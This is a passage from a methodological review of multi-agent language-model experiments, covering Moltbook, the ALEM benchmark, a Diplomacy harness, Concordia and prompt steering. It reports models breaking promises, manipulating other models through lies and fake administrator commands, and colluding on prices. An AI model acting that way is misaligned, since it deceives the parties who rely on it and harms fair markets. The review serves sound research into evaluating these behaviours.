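A scripted facilitator can structure the whole run. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) applies the SociA paradigm to four models. Ten agents talk over 16 turns while an automated facilitator follows a fixed script that starts with harmless topics and escalates to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. Every agent reads the full transcript of earlier turns and can speak publicly, whisper to particular agents, or write a private monologue that only the researcher sees.

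Such a group can't stall in the way the classroom did, because the next event comes whatever the agents do. All runs also receive the same pressure in the same order, so a difference between two groups must come from something other than the script. Fukui used this to compare forms of ethical instruction: none, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, and a description of the agent as a morally reflective being. The main outcome was a dissociation index,

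DI = z(monologue ratio) + z(protective) − z(sexual)

where each z is a standardised score, computed separately for Japanese and English, and the last two terms refer to protective and sexual content.

With Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, the short rules raised the index, adding reasons lowered it again, and the moral self-description raised it. None of the other three models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Sonnet 4.5) reproduced the pattern. The Llama runs came from Fukui's earlier study, so the new evidence is mainly that the pattern did not generalise. The differences between models are also some evidence that the script did not determine the responses.

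The index is hard to interpret because more protective language and less sexual content both raise it, so a group that simply resists the facilitator can score as dissociated. The control condition also included moral guidance, because every agent received a prefix of alignment instructions.

The experimenter induces the pressure in Fukui's paradigm, so it is too generous to describe it, as Fukui does, as one in which pathological group dynamics can emerge without the experimenter inducing them. The study can show how agents respond to a facilitator who shames and threatens them, but not whether a group of agents would start doing so by itself. Because the script is fixed, the next demand follows even if all the agents refuse at one turn, when real bullies might not attempt it.

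### Moltbook, where agents have no common task

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum that opened in late January 2026, where only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. The agents have no shared task, milestones or assigned roles, and there is no facilitator to restart a conversation that has stopped. Li and Tao list it among the demonstrations that encouraged researchers to believe that role-playing agents in a network are enough to make a society.

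Most of what outsiders know about coordination on the forum comes from its public records. *Molt Dynamics* (Yee and Sharma, 2026) introduced the forum as an environment where over 770,000 autonomous agents interact without human participation. A later version of the paper, *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026), examines the 90,704 agents that were active over three weeks. It groups them into clusters by their position in the network of replies and mentions. One cluster, a periphery with little activity, contained 93.5% of the agents, and another 4.9% were active contributors.

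A second classification, based on posting habits, labelled 91.0% of the agents generalists and 8.4% initiators. The other three roles together made up less than 1%. Even these figures may overstate how much the agents' roles differed, because an "initiator" is only an agent that posts a lot relative to its other activity, and there is no evidence that other agents relied on initiators to start discussions.

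Yee and Koh also looked for agents solving problems together. They searched 60,045 technical threads for those that lasted at least 30 minutes, included a technical keyword, and had at least three agents and five comments. They found 164. Only 11 of these (6.7%) reached the threshold for success, and on average the group threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities. Yee and Koh warn that groups may have gathered around harder problems. Also, 70% of the score depends on code, tests and valid syntax, so a thread that solved a problem in plain words would almost certainly count as a failure. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that working together made the agents worse, though there is better evidence that sustained technical collaboration was rare.

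Ordinary conversation was also thin. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Unlike the students in the classroom, who fell silent, these agents kept posting but mostly ignored one another.

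Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this to the structure Moltbook does have. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist. An agent that installs Moltbook's instructions adds a step to that checklist in which it fetches a file from Moltbook's server and follows it. The file directs the agent to check the feed and perhaps comment or post, and then the session ends.

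Moltbook changed its instructions six times during the study, so Zerhoudi and colleagues could compare agents' behaviour before and after. Hard constraints such as rate limits and content filters had immediate effects. Agents ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. These comparisons have no control group, and other things about the platform changed in the same weeks. Still, they suggest that "sparsely structured" only partly describes Moltbook. The platform fixes when agents act and what they do on each visit, but gives them little reason to depend on one another.

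### How much of Moltbook came from people

*Agents in the Wild*, a study of roughly the first nine days of activity by 27,269 agents, reports that they spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, disputes that these developments were spontaneous. An agent that follows its heartbeat schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, but an owner who tells it to post immediately disrupts this pattern. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean, classifying values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1.0 as human-influenced.

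By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between. The remaining 82% of agents in Li's data had posted too little to classify, so he identified human influence in just under 10% of all agents and autonomy in about 3%.

Li then looked for the first appearance of six themes that had attracted press attention. None came from a clearly autonomous agent. Talk of consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all started with accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The evidence on the origin of claims about a secret language was mixed.

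The remaining theme, hostility to humanity, shows how uncertain such tracing is. Li's first version attributed three of the six themes to irregular accounts, and the second adds this theme as a fourth with signs of human origin. The agent that started it had only moderately irregular timing. Li bases his case on a sevenfold drop in the theme's share of posts after a security breach forced the site offline and owners had to reconnect their agents. But the phrase "my human", which he attributes to the platform, also fell, by a factor of almost four, so a decline after the restart isn't enough to show that a theme came from a human.

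Irregular timing has other causes too. *Autoreflection (2026)* points out that an agent may wake off schedule because someone mentioned it, wait out a rate limit, stop posting when its owner closes the laptop, or check the site and decide not to post. On this view, irregular posting is only weak evidence of human involvement, although regular posting is good evidence of automation. The estimates also vary widely. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents (2026)* applied Li's cut-off to a different sample and flagged 20.1% of the agents as human-influenced. A stricter set of timing signs, including long nightly gaps, flagged 8.8% of the same sample.

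Content posted on a regular schedule isn't necessarily spontaneous, either. *When Agents Talk (2026)* describes the files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an owner wrote "found a religion" in such a file and never touched the agent again, Li's method would class the agent's religious posts as autonomous. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen (2026)* draws on interviews with owners and likewise reports that they influence agents mainly through the material, direction and constraints they supply, and much less through individual posts.

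In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these files by placing 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. Average contribution length ranged from 9 to 261 words when they changed the personality file and kept the model constant, and from 92 to 216 words when they changed the model. This shows how much an owner can shape an agent without prompting individual posts. It doesn't establish that personality files generally matter more than models, because each condition had only one agent and the researchers chose personalities as different as possible, including one with instructions to speak rarely.

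Moltbook is poor evidence for what agents do when left alone. Its records don't identify the model behind each agent, and outsiders can't read most of the owners' files. A researcher who built a private version could record both, and could also prompt more conversation by adding a checklist step that has agents read and answer replies to their own posts. The researcher could then study how agents argue over several turns, but could no longer judge from the number of replies whether agents seek conversation.

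## Designing the task and the interface

Agents on Moltbook lose nothing by ignoring one another. If a builder wants more interaction, it is better to design a task in which agents who ignore one another get less done. The builder could instead tell the agents to cooperate, but then they would be cooperating partly because the prompt told them to. The interface determines how much the agents must do themselves to find and use chances to cooperate.

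### Tasks in which agents need one another

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, present a testbed of this kind called ALEM. It is a survival game in which a warrior, a forager and a miner gather resources, craft tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. The agents depend on one another over different stretches of time. If one agent acts at time t and another at time t′, the separation between the two actions is

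Δt = |t − t′|

In a long-range dependency, Δt is large. For example, one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe, which lets another mine stone much later. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a few steps. In a synchronous task, Δt is zero, because two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same step.

In every episode, the program randomly chooses which trees, ores, building sites and monsters require joint work and how many agents each one needs, so a memorised routine is of little use. Some synchronous targets yield nothing to a lone agent. Others yield something to a lone agent and a bonus to a group, which creates what game theorists call an assurance game, where waiting for the group is the better choice only if the teammates turn up.

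ALEM also gives agents a reason to divide the work, through what Tessera and colleagues call soft specialisation. Any agent may attempt any job, but on jobs that belong to a role, a specialist in that role always succeeds, while other agents succeed with probability 1 − α.

Suppose a warrior needs a piece of stone. It can craft a pickaxe, which is the miner's speciality, or ask the miner for stone. A non-specialist's attempt to craft the pickaxe fails with probability α, so the warrior needs 1/(1 − α) attempts on average. With α = 0.3, that is about 1.4 attempts, so the warrior does better alone if asking and waiting would take four turns. With α = 0.9, it needs ten attempts on average and has a 59% chance of still having no pickaxe after five, so it should ask the miner.

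The same α sets the time allowed for a handover. With α = 0.3, the window lasts 9 to 17 steps, so a teammate seven steps away can walk over after the first agent has started. With α = 0.9, it lasts 3 to 6 steps and that teammate would arrive too late, so the agents have to agree on the job and get into position before either begins. A higher α also makes shared targets more likely to need all three agents. Changing α doesn't change the map or the number of joint targets, so researchers can compare an easy and a hard version of the same world.

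None of this depends on an instruction to cooperate, but ALEM's sample prompt describes the game as cooperative and tells the agent to pursue its goals "while coordinating with teammates". A researcher who wants to know whether agents seek help unprompted should remove this wording and rename achievements such as "Coord Build Shelter".

### Separating skill at the game from coordination

Tessera and colleagues score a team on two kinds of achievement. Ordinary achievements, such as crafting a sword, earn base reward, and those that involve joint work earn coordination reward. Each score is a percentage of the maximum available in its category. The table gives results for the hard setting, α = 0.9, where each language-model team was three copies of one model.

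| Team | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Agents trained on ALEM for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 came close to Gemini on base reward but earned only a quarter as much coordination reward, less than Gemma-4-26B, which was much weaker at the ordinary game. GPT-5.4's agents traded more than any other team, 48.9 times per evaluation compared with 29.3 for Gemini, but this local help rarely developed into joint work. Tessera and colleagues conclude that competence at individual tasks does not imply competence at coordination.

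The scores support this for the scaffold tested, but they don't show why GPT-5.4 did badly. The agents' instructions are to unlock as many achievements as possible, with no guidance on how to divide their time. A team that could synchronise its actions but preferred to craft swords would score about the same as a team that couldn't synchronise. Researchers could separate inability from preference by rerunning the same teams with rewards only for joint achievements.

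Response format also affected some scores. The parser could read at least 98% of the actions from 11 of the 13 models, but only about 62% from Gemma-4-26B. When repeated attempts fail, the program makes the agent do nothing that turn. Gemma-4-26B might therefore have coordinated even better with a more forgiving parser.

For most of the language models, α made little difference. Their average total reward was 6.1% on the easy and medium settings and 6.2% on the hard one, while the reward of the best trained agents fell from 21.4% to 15.3%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most language-model teams coordinate too unreliably for the setting to matter. A shorter handover window cannot hurt a team that hardly ever attempts a handover. A builder who adds a difficulty setting should check that it affects the agents under study, because unchanged scores could otherwise be mistaken for robustness.

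Some kinds of joint work were much harder than others. Handovers were relatively easy because they leave some slack. On synchronous targets that give no reward to a lone agent, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best models earned 9%. Construction requires a team to collect materials, meet at a site and build in the same step. Gemini earned 7% of the reward for it, and no other language model earned more than 2%.

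### How much to tell the agents about the task

All these results depend on what information the interface gives the agents. By default, ALEM's prompt explains how joint actions work, and the observations show where they are possible. One sample observation includes a nearby tree's position relative to the agent and a note that the tree "requires 3 agents to select Do simultaneously (fails alone)". During a handover, the agent can also see how many steps remain.

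Tessera and colleagues tested the effect of this information on Gemma-4-31B in the hard setting. The agents could send messages in all three conditions.

| Information given | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of actions, names of achievements | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| The above and a guide to the base game | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| The above, coordination rules and cues during play | 7.3% | 8.8% |

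The jump from 0.7% to 8.8% could be read as revealing an ability that a poor interface had hidden, or as the result of the experimenters supplying the answer. Both readings are partly right, because the two conditions test different things.

The program randomly decides how many agents a tree needs, so an agent without cues can find out only by trying. An agent that strikes a three-agent tree alone and gets nothing has little reason to suspect that two more agents would help. The 0.7% score therefore mostly reflects a failure to discover a hidden rule and does not establish that Gemma cannot coordinate.

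With the cues, the agents no longer have to discover the rule, but they still have to choose a target, agree on who stands where, get there without blocking one another and act in the same step. Gemma's teams missed more than 90% of the coordination reward even with the cues, so the cues can hardly have supplied the whole answer. The results did show that the agents had some ability to work together once they knew it was possible. Tessera and colleagues also describe ALEM as evaluating whether agents can infer the need for coordination from what they observe, but that description is too strong when the interface states the need in words.

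The cues are worth keeping in the main benchmark because the trained agents also observe the coordination requirements and handover countdowns. Withholding this information from the language models alone would make the comparison unfair.

The test added the rules and the cues together, so it cannot show which helped. A condition with only the rules would be particularly useful because it would test discovery without making it nearly hopeless. Agents would know that some targets need several agents but would have to find out which targets those are.

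The coordination rules and cues may also have changed how the agents spent their time, since Gemma's base reward in the full game fell from 10.1% to 7.3% when they were added. The reward was 12.8% when one agent played alone, 10.1% in a team with specialised roles but no joint tasks, and 7.3% in the full game with the rules and cues. Tessera and colleagues take this decline as evidence that the multi-agent structure adds difficulty. But since base reward was also 10.1% in the full game without the rules and cues, the last part of the decline may come from agents leaving ordinary work to attempt joint work that the interface had pointed out. This is only a possibility, because the confidence intervals overlap and the comparison covers only one model.

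### Reading the board and submitting orders in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players also need one another, though no rule requires them to cooperate. Players representing seven European powers negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously. A power wins by controlling 18 supply centres, the territories that sustain armies and fleets. A unit usually can't take a defended territory without support from another unit, so players look for allies, whom they may later betray.

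Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. They refined the interface until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a match. The harness turns the game state into text that lists every power's units and supply centres. For each of the agent's own units, it adds the neighbouring territories, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres the agent does not hold, with the shortest route to each. The prompt also lists legal moves. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds or returns an unusable order, the harness tries again. If that also fails, it orders the unit to hold its position.

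Some of these features do little more than prevent errors, while others influence how the agent plays.

| Part of the interface | Problem it prevents | Strategy it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Board state as text | Misreading the map | Little, if it covers every power alike |
| Retries | Turns lost to bad formatting | Almost none |
| Nearest enemies and centres | Mistakes about distances and routes | Draws attention to threats and targets |
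| List of legal moves | Illegal orders | Makes the listed moves easier to choose |
| Holding by default | A stalled game | Makes a failed response look like caution |
| Labels from Enemy to Ally | Descriptions that are hard to compare | Limits how agents can describe relationships |

A human player could read the nearest enemies and centres from the map, so this analysis reveals no hidden information. But it replaces part of the player's reasoning and directs the player's attention. It lists the centres each unit might capture next, but the sample text has no corresponding entry for an ally's unit that needs help.

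The list of legal moves has a similar slant. It includes the support an agent can give its own units but not the support it could give other powers, which the prompt tells the agent to work out for itself. But the sample list for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol does include support that Turkish units could give Russia. An agent can therefore see what help it might receive more easily than what help it could offer.

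This omission could have affected one of the paper's findings. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made during negotiations and judge whether they kept them. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another power, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But keeping a promise of support requires an order that the list leaves out, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. An agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which is also what the program orders after a failed response. Some apparent betrayals may therefore have resulted from badly written orders. This can't explain all of them, because the models also broke 60% to 78% of their promises to take part in attacks, and many attacks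 need only a listed move. Counting how many broken promises followed an invalid order would help to show how many were mistakes.

The default order also makes caution harder to measure. In the benchmark games, the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Mistral-Small, one of the smaller models, held with 58.9% of its orders before Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to encourage attack. Failed responses could account for only a small part of those holds, so the model must have chosen most of them. With a less passive model, defaults could make up a much larger share of the holds. A log should mark every order that the program substituted.

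The relationship labels affect both play and measurement. After each round of negotiation, an agent must label every other power Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally. The program puts these labels into later prompts, and the researchers score them from −2 to 2. An agent can't use them to record that a neighbour is an ally in the west and a rival in the east, or an ally only until autumn. It can write these details in its private diary, but the labels from the fixed scale still appear in its prompt every turn.

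Duffy and colleagues also used the labels to measure persuasion. They set up a position in which every other power regarded one player as an enemy, and told that player to win them over. They counted an attempt as successful if another power changed its label from Enemy to anything else. Lying succeeded 11% of the time by this measure. The study did not test whether the other powers stopped attacking, though a changed label may well lead to a changed plan. A builder who needs such labels for analysis could have a separate model assign them after the game, so that the players never see the scale.

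### Which changes to the display helped

Duffy and colleagues also tested changes to the information in the order prompt. They took one moment from a game and replayed it many times, with a small model called Devstral-Small playing all seven powers. Three changes improved the success of its orders, and combining them worked best:

- repeating the possible moves in a short list after the longer analysis
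- explaining how support works, with 12 examples
- leaving out the history of earlier orders

The measure was the share of orders that succeeded. A valid move can fail because two units try to enter the same territory, so this share does not show how far each change reduced invalid orders. The explanation of support, for example, hardly improved the success of support orders, and most of the gain came from ordinary moves. The examples may have helped the model write orders correctly, or they may have led it to choose moves that met less resistance.

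The repeated list is the least intrusive of the three changes because it adds no information. Removing the history is riskier. Duffy and colleagues tried it because earlier orders tended to influence the models, and removing them is reasonable in a test of tactical skill. But those orders also show who attacked whom, so in a study of trust or retaliation, removing them would take away some of the evidence an agent should base its decision on. The diary might preserve the important events if the agent wrote them down.

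Orders succeeded less often as the prompt grew longer. The prompt grows with the number of units a power controls, so a model that plays well faces a harder reading task later in the game. Researchers could test whether a large power loses momentum because of its strategy or the length of its prompt by adding harmless detail to a small power's prompt until it is equally long.

### A language model as the referee

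A fixed list of moves limits what researchers can discover. If agents in a fishing game can choose only how many fish to take, none can propose hiring a guard or secretly mend a rival's net. ALEM is a compromise that combines fixed actions with free-text messages. Concordia, the library used for the contest on cooperation, lets agents describe any action in their own words.

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, explain how this works. The game master looks after everything the agents don't control. It is itself built from a language model with a memory, and it repeatedly has to answer four questions:

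1. What is the state of the world?
2. What event results from the agent's attempted action?
3. What does each agent observe of the event?
4. How does the event change the variables that the experimenter tracks?

For the second question, the program samples a statement of the event from the language model,

e ~ p(· | f(z), a)

where a is the attempted action, z is the game master's current description of the world, and f turns that description into a prompt. The statement goes into the game master's memory. The program then updates the description and generates an observation for each agent that the game master judges to have noticed the event.

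Suppose an agent in a fishing village writes that it will go out at night and take more than its quota. The game master decides whether the boat gets out of the harbour, how many fish the agent catches and whether a neighbour sees the lamp. The experimenter may have no rules for these outcomes, in which case the language model acting as game master generates plausible ones. Stories in which a cheat gets caught are common in the texts that language models are trained on. If the game master catches most cheats for that reason, the agents will see cheating fail and may stop trying. The experimenter would then observe restraint that came from the game master's tendency to produce familiar stories, and could not detect this by reading the agents' prompts.

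With such a referee, the environment also contains a language model. If the agents and the referee run on the same model, they are likely to share assumptions about what people do and what happens next. The agents' plans could then succeed more often than they should, because the referee judges them using the same assumptions that produced them. Because the referee's outputs are sampled, the same action in the same situation can also have a different outcome in the next run.

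Concordia reduces the game master's freedom through grounded variables, which are quantities such as money, votes or fish that the program tracks explicitly. If an agent tries to pay more than it has, the game master can reject the action and tell the agent it was invalid. The components that describe the world can also contain ordinary code or an established scientific model. In their later paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a range of designs, from a game master that accepts whatever its language model invents to one that stays close to hard-coded limits.

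How much a study should fix in code depends on the outcome it reports. If the outcome is the size of the fish stock, code should determine the catch, the growth of the stock and the chance of detection, while the language model can still describe the weather and the conversation in the harbour. If the outcome is the new rules that villagers invent, the language-model referee needs more freedom, because nobody can program the consequences of those rules in advance.

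Builders can also measure the referee's influence directly. They can save a situation, submit the same action 50 times and count the different outcomes, then repeat the test after replacing the referee's model but keeping the same agents. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend varying the wording and incidental details to check that they don't affect the result. They also advise making as few modelling choices as possible and keeping those choices general, because complicated models tend to be brittle.

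### Worlds that suit language models

La Malfa and colleagues object that many multi-agent systems built on language models lack properly structured environments and rely on oversimplified designs centred on the model. Researchers may choose text worlds with tidy turns and short lists of actions because language models handle these well. Agents that coordinate in such a world might fail in one with noisy images, delays or physical obstacles that nobody describes to them.

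The Diplomacy harness partly fits this description because Duffy and colleagues adjusted the display until a small model could cope with it. But they didn't change the game's rules, which are much older than language models. ALEM's text interface gives agents the direction and distance of every visible tree, so they don't have to recognise trees in an image. The world behind the text is still hard. It extends a game that researchers built for reinforcement learning, and agents trained in it for a billion steps earned only 15.3% of the total reward on the hard setting.

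The objection applies more strongly to Concordia when its game master improvises, because a language model then generates the world as well as the behaviour. The only events that can happen are ones the model would generate. Grounded variables help only with quantities the experimenter chose to track.

A convenient interface is therefore easier to defend than a convenient world. Researchers can keep the rules fixed, change the interface and measure the effect. ALEM would allow this test because it also provides observations as images and numerical arrays. Tessera and colleagues gave their language models only the text and left models that can read images for future work. Running one such model on the same worlds with text and then with images would show how much its coordination depends on having the scene described in words.

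## Writing goals, personas and advice into the prompt

An agent that understands its interface still needs direction. The builder supplies it in the prompt, usually as a goal, and often adds advice and a description of the agent's character. These additions keep agents from drifting, but with each one the builder also determines in advance part of what the experiment could have revealed.

### From the rules to the outcome

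The table sorts prompt content by how much it normally determines the outcome. The sample lines are for a study of whether ten agents who share a lake preserve its fish.

| Content | Sample line | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "The lake holds up to 100 tonnes. Fish left at the end of a month double, up to that limit." | Everything the agents do |
| Payoffs | "You earn one coin for each tonne you land." | How much the agents care about coins, now or later |
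| Goal | "Earn as much as you can over 12 months." | How to earn it, alone or together |
| Advice on method | "Agree on a quota before anyone fishes." | The size of the quota and whether agents keep to it |
| Disposition | "You are careful and think of future generations." | How much income the agent gives up |
| Outcome | "Take no more than five tonnes a month, so that the lake stays full." | Whether the agent obeys |

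If ten agents each take five tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 50 tonnes double to 100, so the last line gives the agents the solution.

A capability study can usually include everything down to the disposition. The outcome line undermines the study because an agent can follow it without understanding how fish regrow. Advice also undermines the study if it gives away the skill under test, as "Agree on a quota" does when the study tests whether agents think of quotas.

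In a propensity study, even the goal is a problem, because "Earn as much as you can" gives agents a reason to take more fish and "over 12 months" gives them a reason to leave some. Agents with no goal might do nothing, so the builder may have to give them one and limit the claim to agents that pursue it. The advice and the disposition both push agents towards restraint, so they invalidate the study.

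A simulation of real villagers can include the advice if the villagers themselves receive it. Describing the agents as careful compromises the simulation unless there is evidence that these villagers are careful, and even then the researcher can't report their carefulness as a finding. The builder of an engineered team can use all six lines, and only has to worry that a line suits one situation too well. For example, agents who always take five tonnes each will reduce a stock of 60 to ten, which doubles to 20, and they will empty the lake the next month.

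The order is a guide and has exceptions. A rule that forbids landing more than five tonnes constrains the outcome more than any disposition could. Goals that look alike can also have different effects.

### Two ways to ask for profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. Both main prompts made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. One added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were higher with the reminder about profitability.

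None of these prompts instructs the agent to collude. Mentioning sales rather than some other fact draws the agent's attention to undercutting, even though the reminder looks like a plain fact about the market, which would place it among the rules. Leaving out both reminders would not make the prompt neutral either, because the instruction to maximise profit remains. A researcher who studies pricing can test several reasonable wordings of the goal and report the range of prices. Fish and colleagues measured the size of these differences in GPT-4, so a builder would have to measure them again for a current model.

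### Advice on how to collaborate

Advice in the prompt on how to do a task can determine whether a benchmark shows any difference between models. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a cooking game in which two agents have to work together. Each agent has its own ingredients and utensils, the two exchange items across a shared counter, and only one knows the recipe. The baseline prompts explain the rules, actions and message format, and include procedures for correcting errors and reflecting on them.

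With these prompts, larger models generally did better. The table gives success rates for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024. Harder levels require more collaborative actions.

| Parameters | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 billion | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 44% | 14% |
| 72 billion | 78% | 64% | 14% |

*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, examines how far the relation between model size and performance depends on the scaffold. When models received clear instructions on how to collaborate, performance rose with model size, whether a model worked with a copy of itself or with a different model. Without such instructions, the models struggled to find effective ways to collaborate, and the relation broke down.

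As with the cues in ALEM, the instructions may have revealed an existing ability, but they also changed the test. Agents that are given a method only have to follow it, and larger models are usually better at following instructions. Without one, they have to devise a method and get their partner to adopt it, often while the partner is proposing something else, and a model that follows instructions well could still be poor at this.

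The relation between model size and success can also disappear because the task is too hard for every model. On the two hardest levels of the game, none of the ten models Sun and colleagues tested succeeded more than 6% of the time, so success rates there are of little use for judging the effect of size. Their measure of partial progress, which compares an agent's actions with reference solutions and penalises redundant ones, still separated the models. On level 6, the smallest Qwen model scored 4.5% and the largest 18.5%. A builder who removes advice from a prompt should also record partial progress, since otherwise a weak relation with size and a uniformly low score look the same.

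Whether the test prompt should include instructions depends on where the agents will work. The test with instructions is relevant if one company deploys all the agents and gives them a common protocol, but the test without them is closer to the real situation if the agents will meet others whose builders wrote different instructions. Reporting both scores takes little extra work and shows how much of the collaboration depended on the builder's instructions.

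### Advice that contains a calculation

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a shared fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse*, using the GovSim testbed. They tested 15 models, and even the best kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. They also gave agents a line based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The line stated how much each agent could take at the current stock and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Agents with this line preserved the resource significantly better.

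The improvement has at least two possible causes. Asking what would happen if everyone acted alike may have made the agents consider one another. But the line also gave them the sustainable catch, so they no longer had to calculate it. An agent that wanted to preserve the fish might have failed earlier only because it misjudged that number. An agent indifferent to the others could have used the number too, since a collapse would end its own income.

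A builder could separate these causes by testing two more prompts, one that gives only the sustainable catch and another that asks what would happen if everyone did the same but gives no number. If the number alone produced most of the improvement, that would suggest the original failures came more from poor calculation than from greed. The GovSim results are for models from 2024. The number would help a current model less if it can work out the sustainable catch by itself, so any remaining effect would be easier to attribute to the moral question.

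### Urging attack in Diplomacy

Successive prompts in the Diplomacy harness described earlier move from giving advice to nearly specifying an outcome. Duffy and colleagues noticed that models often ordered their units to hold when they could have attacked, so they rewrote the prompts three times and recorded how often Mistral-Small ordered a hold.

| Prompt | What Duffy and colleagues added | Share of hold orders |
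|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Minimal instruction | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | An order of priority that puts support for the agent's own attacks before support for allies | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Arguments that holding wastes a turn and that even failed attacks are useful | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Absolute language, numerical targets and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Version 1 gives advice on method, but it also affects cooperation because it puts allies second. Version 3 goes much further. It includes the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", which is not a rule of Diplomacy, and compares the agent's units to conquistadors. It also requires the agent to fill in how many centres it will capture, with a number above zero, so the agent commits to attacking before considering whether an attack makes sense.

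The aggressive prompts also improved play. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the baseline prompts and nine of ten with version 3. It also captured nearly twice as many supply centres with version 3. The difference in wins is unlikely to be due to chance (exact test, P about 0.02), but with ten games per prompt the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain may also depend on the opponents, since attacking works best against powers that mostly hold.

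Greater willingness to attack doesn't explain all of the improvement. The share of move orders that succeeded rose with each version, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18% more often with version 3. The extra examples may have taught the models how to write and combine orders, and the language about conquest may have made them attack more often. Duffy and colleagues changed these elements together, so their results don't establish how much each contributed. Testing a prompt with the examples but without the language about conquest would help separate their effects.

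Despite these gains, Duffy and colleagues used simpler prompts with minimal instruction for their benchmark, to avoid biasing the models' behaviour and to measure how they perform by default. This choice matters most for their comparison of playing styles. They report that Qwen3's messages grew more aggressive over the game while Gemini-2.5-Flash's stayed mild. If every model had received version 3, it would have been hard to tell whether high aggression came from the model or the prompt, and real differences in style might have shrunk.

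Minimal prompts can distort a ranking of skill. A model that can attack but holds by default scores badly, and Devstral-Small's nine wins suggest that the baseline prompts concealed some of its ability. The benchmark scores therefore reflect both a model's ability and its default behavior. They correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking based on people's preferences, so they probably reflect more than a tendency to attack. A test of skill alone could give each model whichever of several prompts suits it best. Using version 3 for all of them would be less fair, because smaller models responded particularly strongly to the rewriting.

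The same distinction applies to the persuasion study described earlier. Duffy and colleagues told the player which method to use, such as an apology, a lie or a fake administrator's command, which worked in 31% of attempts. The success rates show how easily one model can manipulate another when told to, but not how often it would lie unprompted.

### How often prompts steer the agents

Unusually, the Diplomacy researchers published their whole series of prompts and kept the strongest version out of their benchmark. Steering instructions may be common in other work. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* examines 576 studies from 350 papers that use language-model agents to study social behaviour. PIMMUR stands for six requirements. Agents should have distinct profiles, influence one another through real interaction and keep a memory between rounds. Researchers should give them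 as few hints as possible (minimal control), keep them unaware of the hypothesis and compare the results with data on real people (realism).

The minimal-control requirement applies most directly to the prompt. The paper counts a line as a violation if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. In a study of rumours, for example, "Talk to your neighbours" is a necessary instruction, while "act sceptically" is steering.

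The definition works well for directives but less well for facts. If a builder removes the sentence explaining that fish regrow, the program still runs, and the agents may well empty the lake. Their earlier restraint would then have depended on that sentence, but calling it steering would be odd, because any real fisher knows that fish breed. A builder who applies the definition should therefore exempt facts that the people or systems under study would have.

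Deleting lines from 576 simulations and running them again was not feasible, so the audit relied on the text of the prompts. Six models each read a study's prompts and its stated goal, then judged whether anything steered the agents towards the behaviour named in the goal. On average they flagged 50.6% of the simulations whose prompts were available. The paper also measures how well each model agreed with human judges, using Cohen's kappa:

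κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

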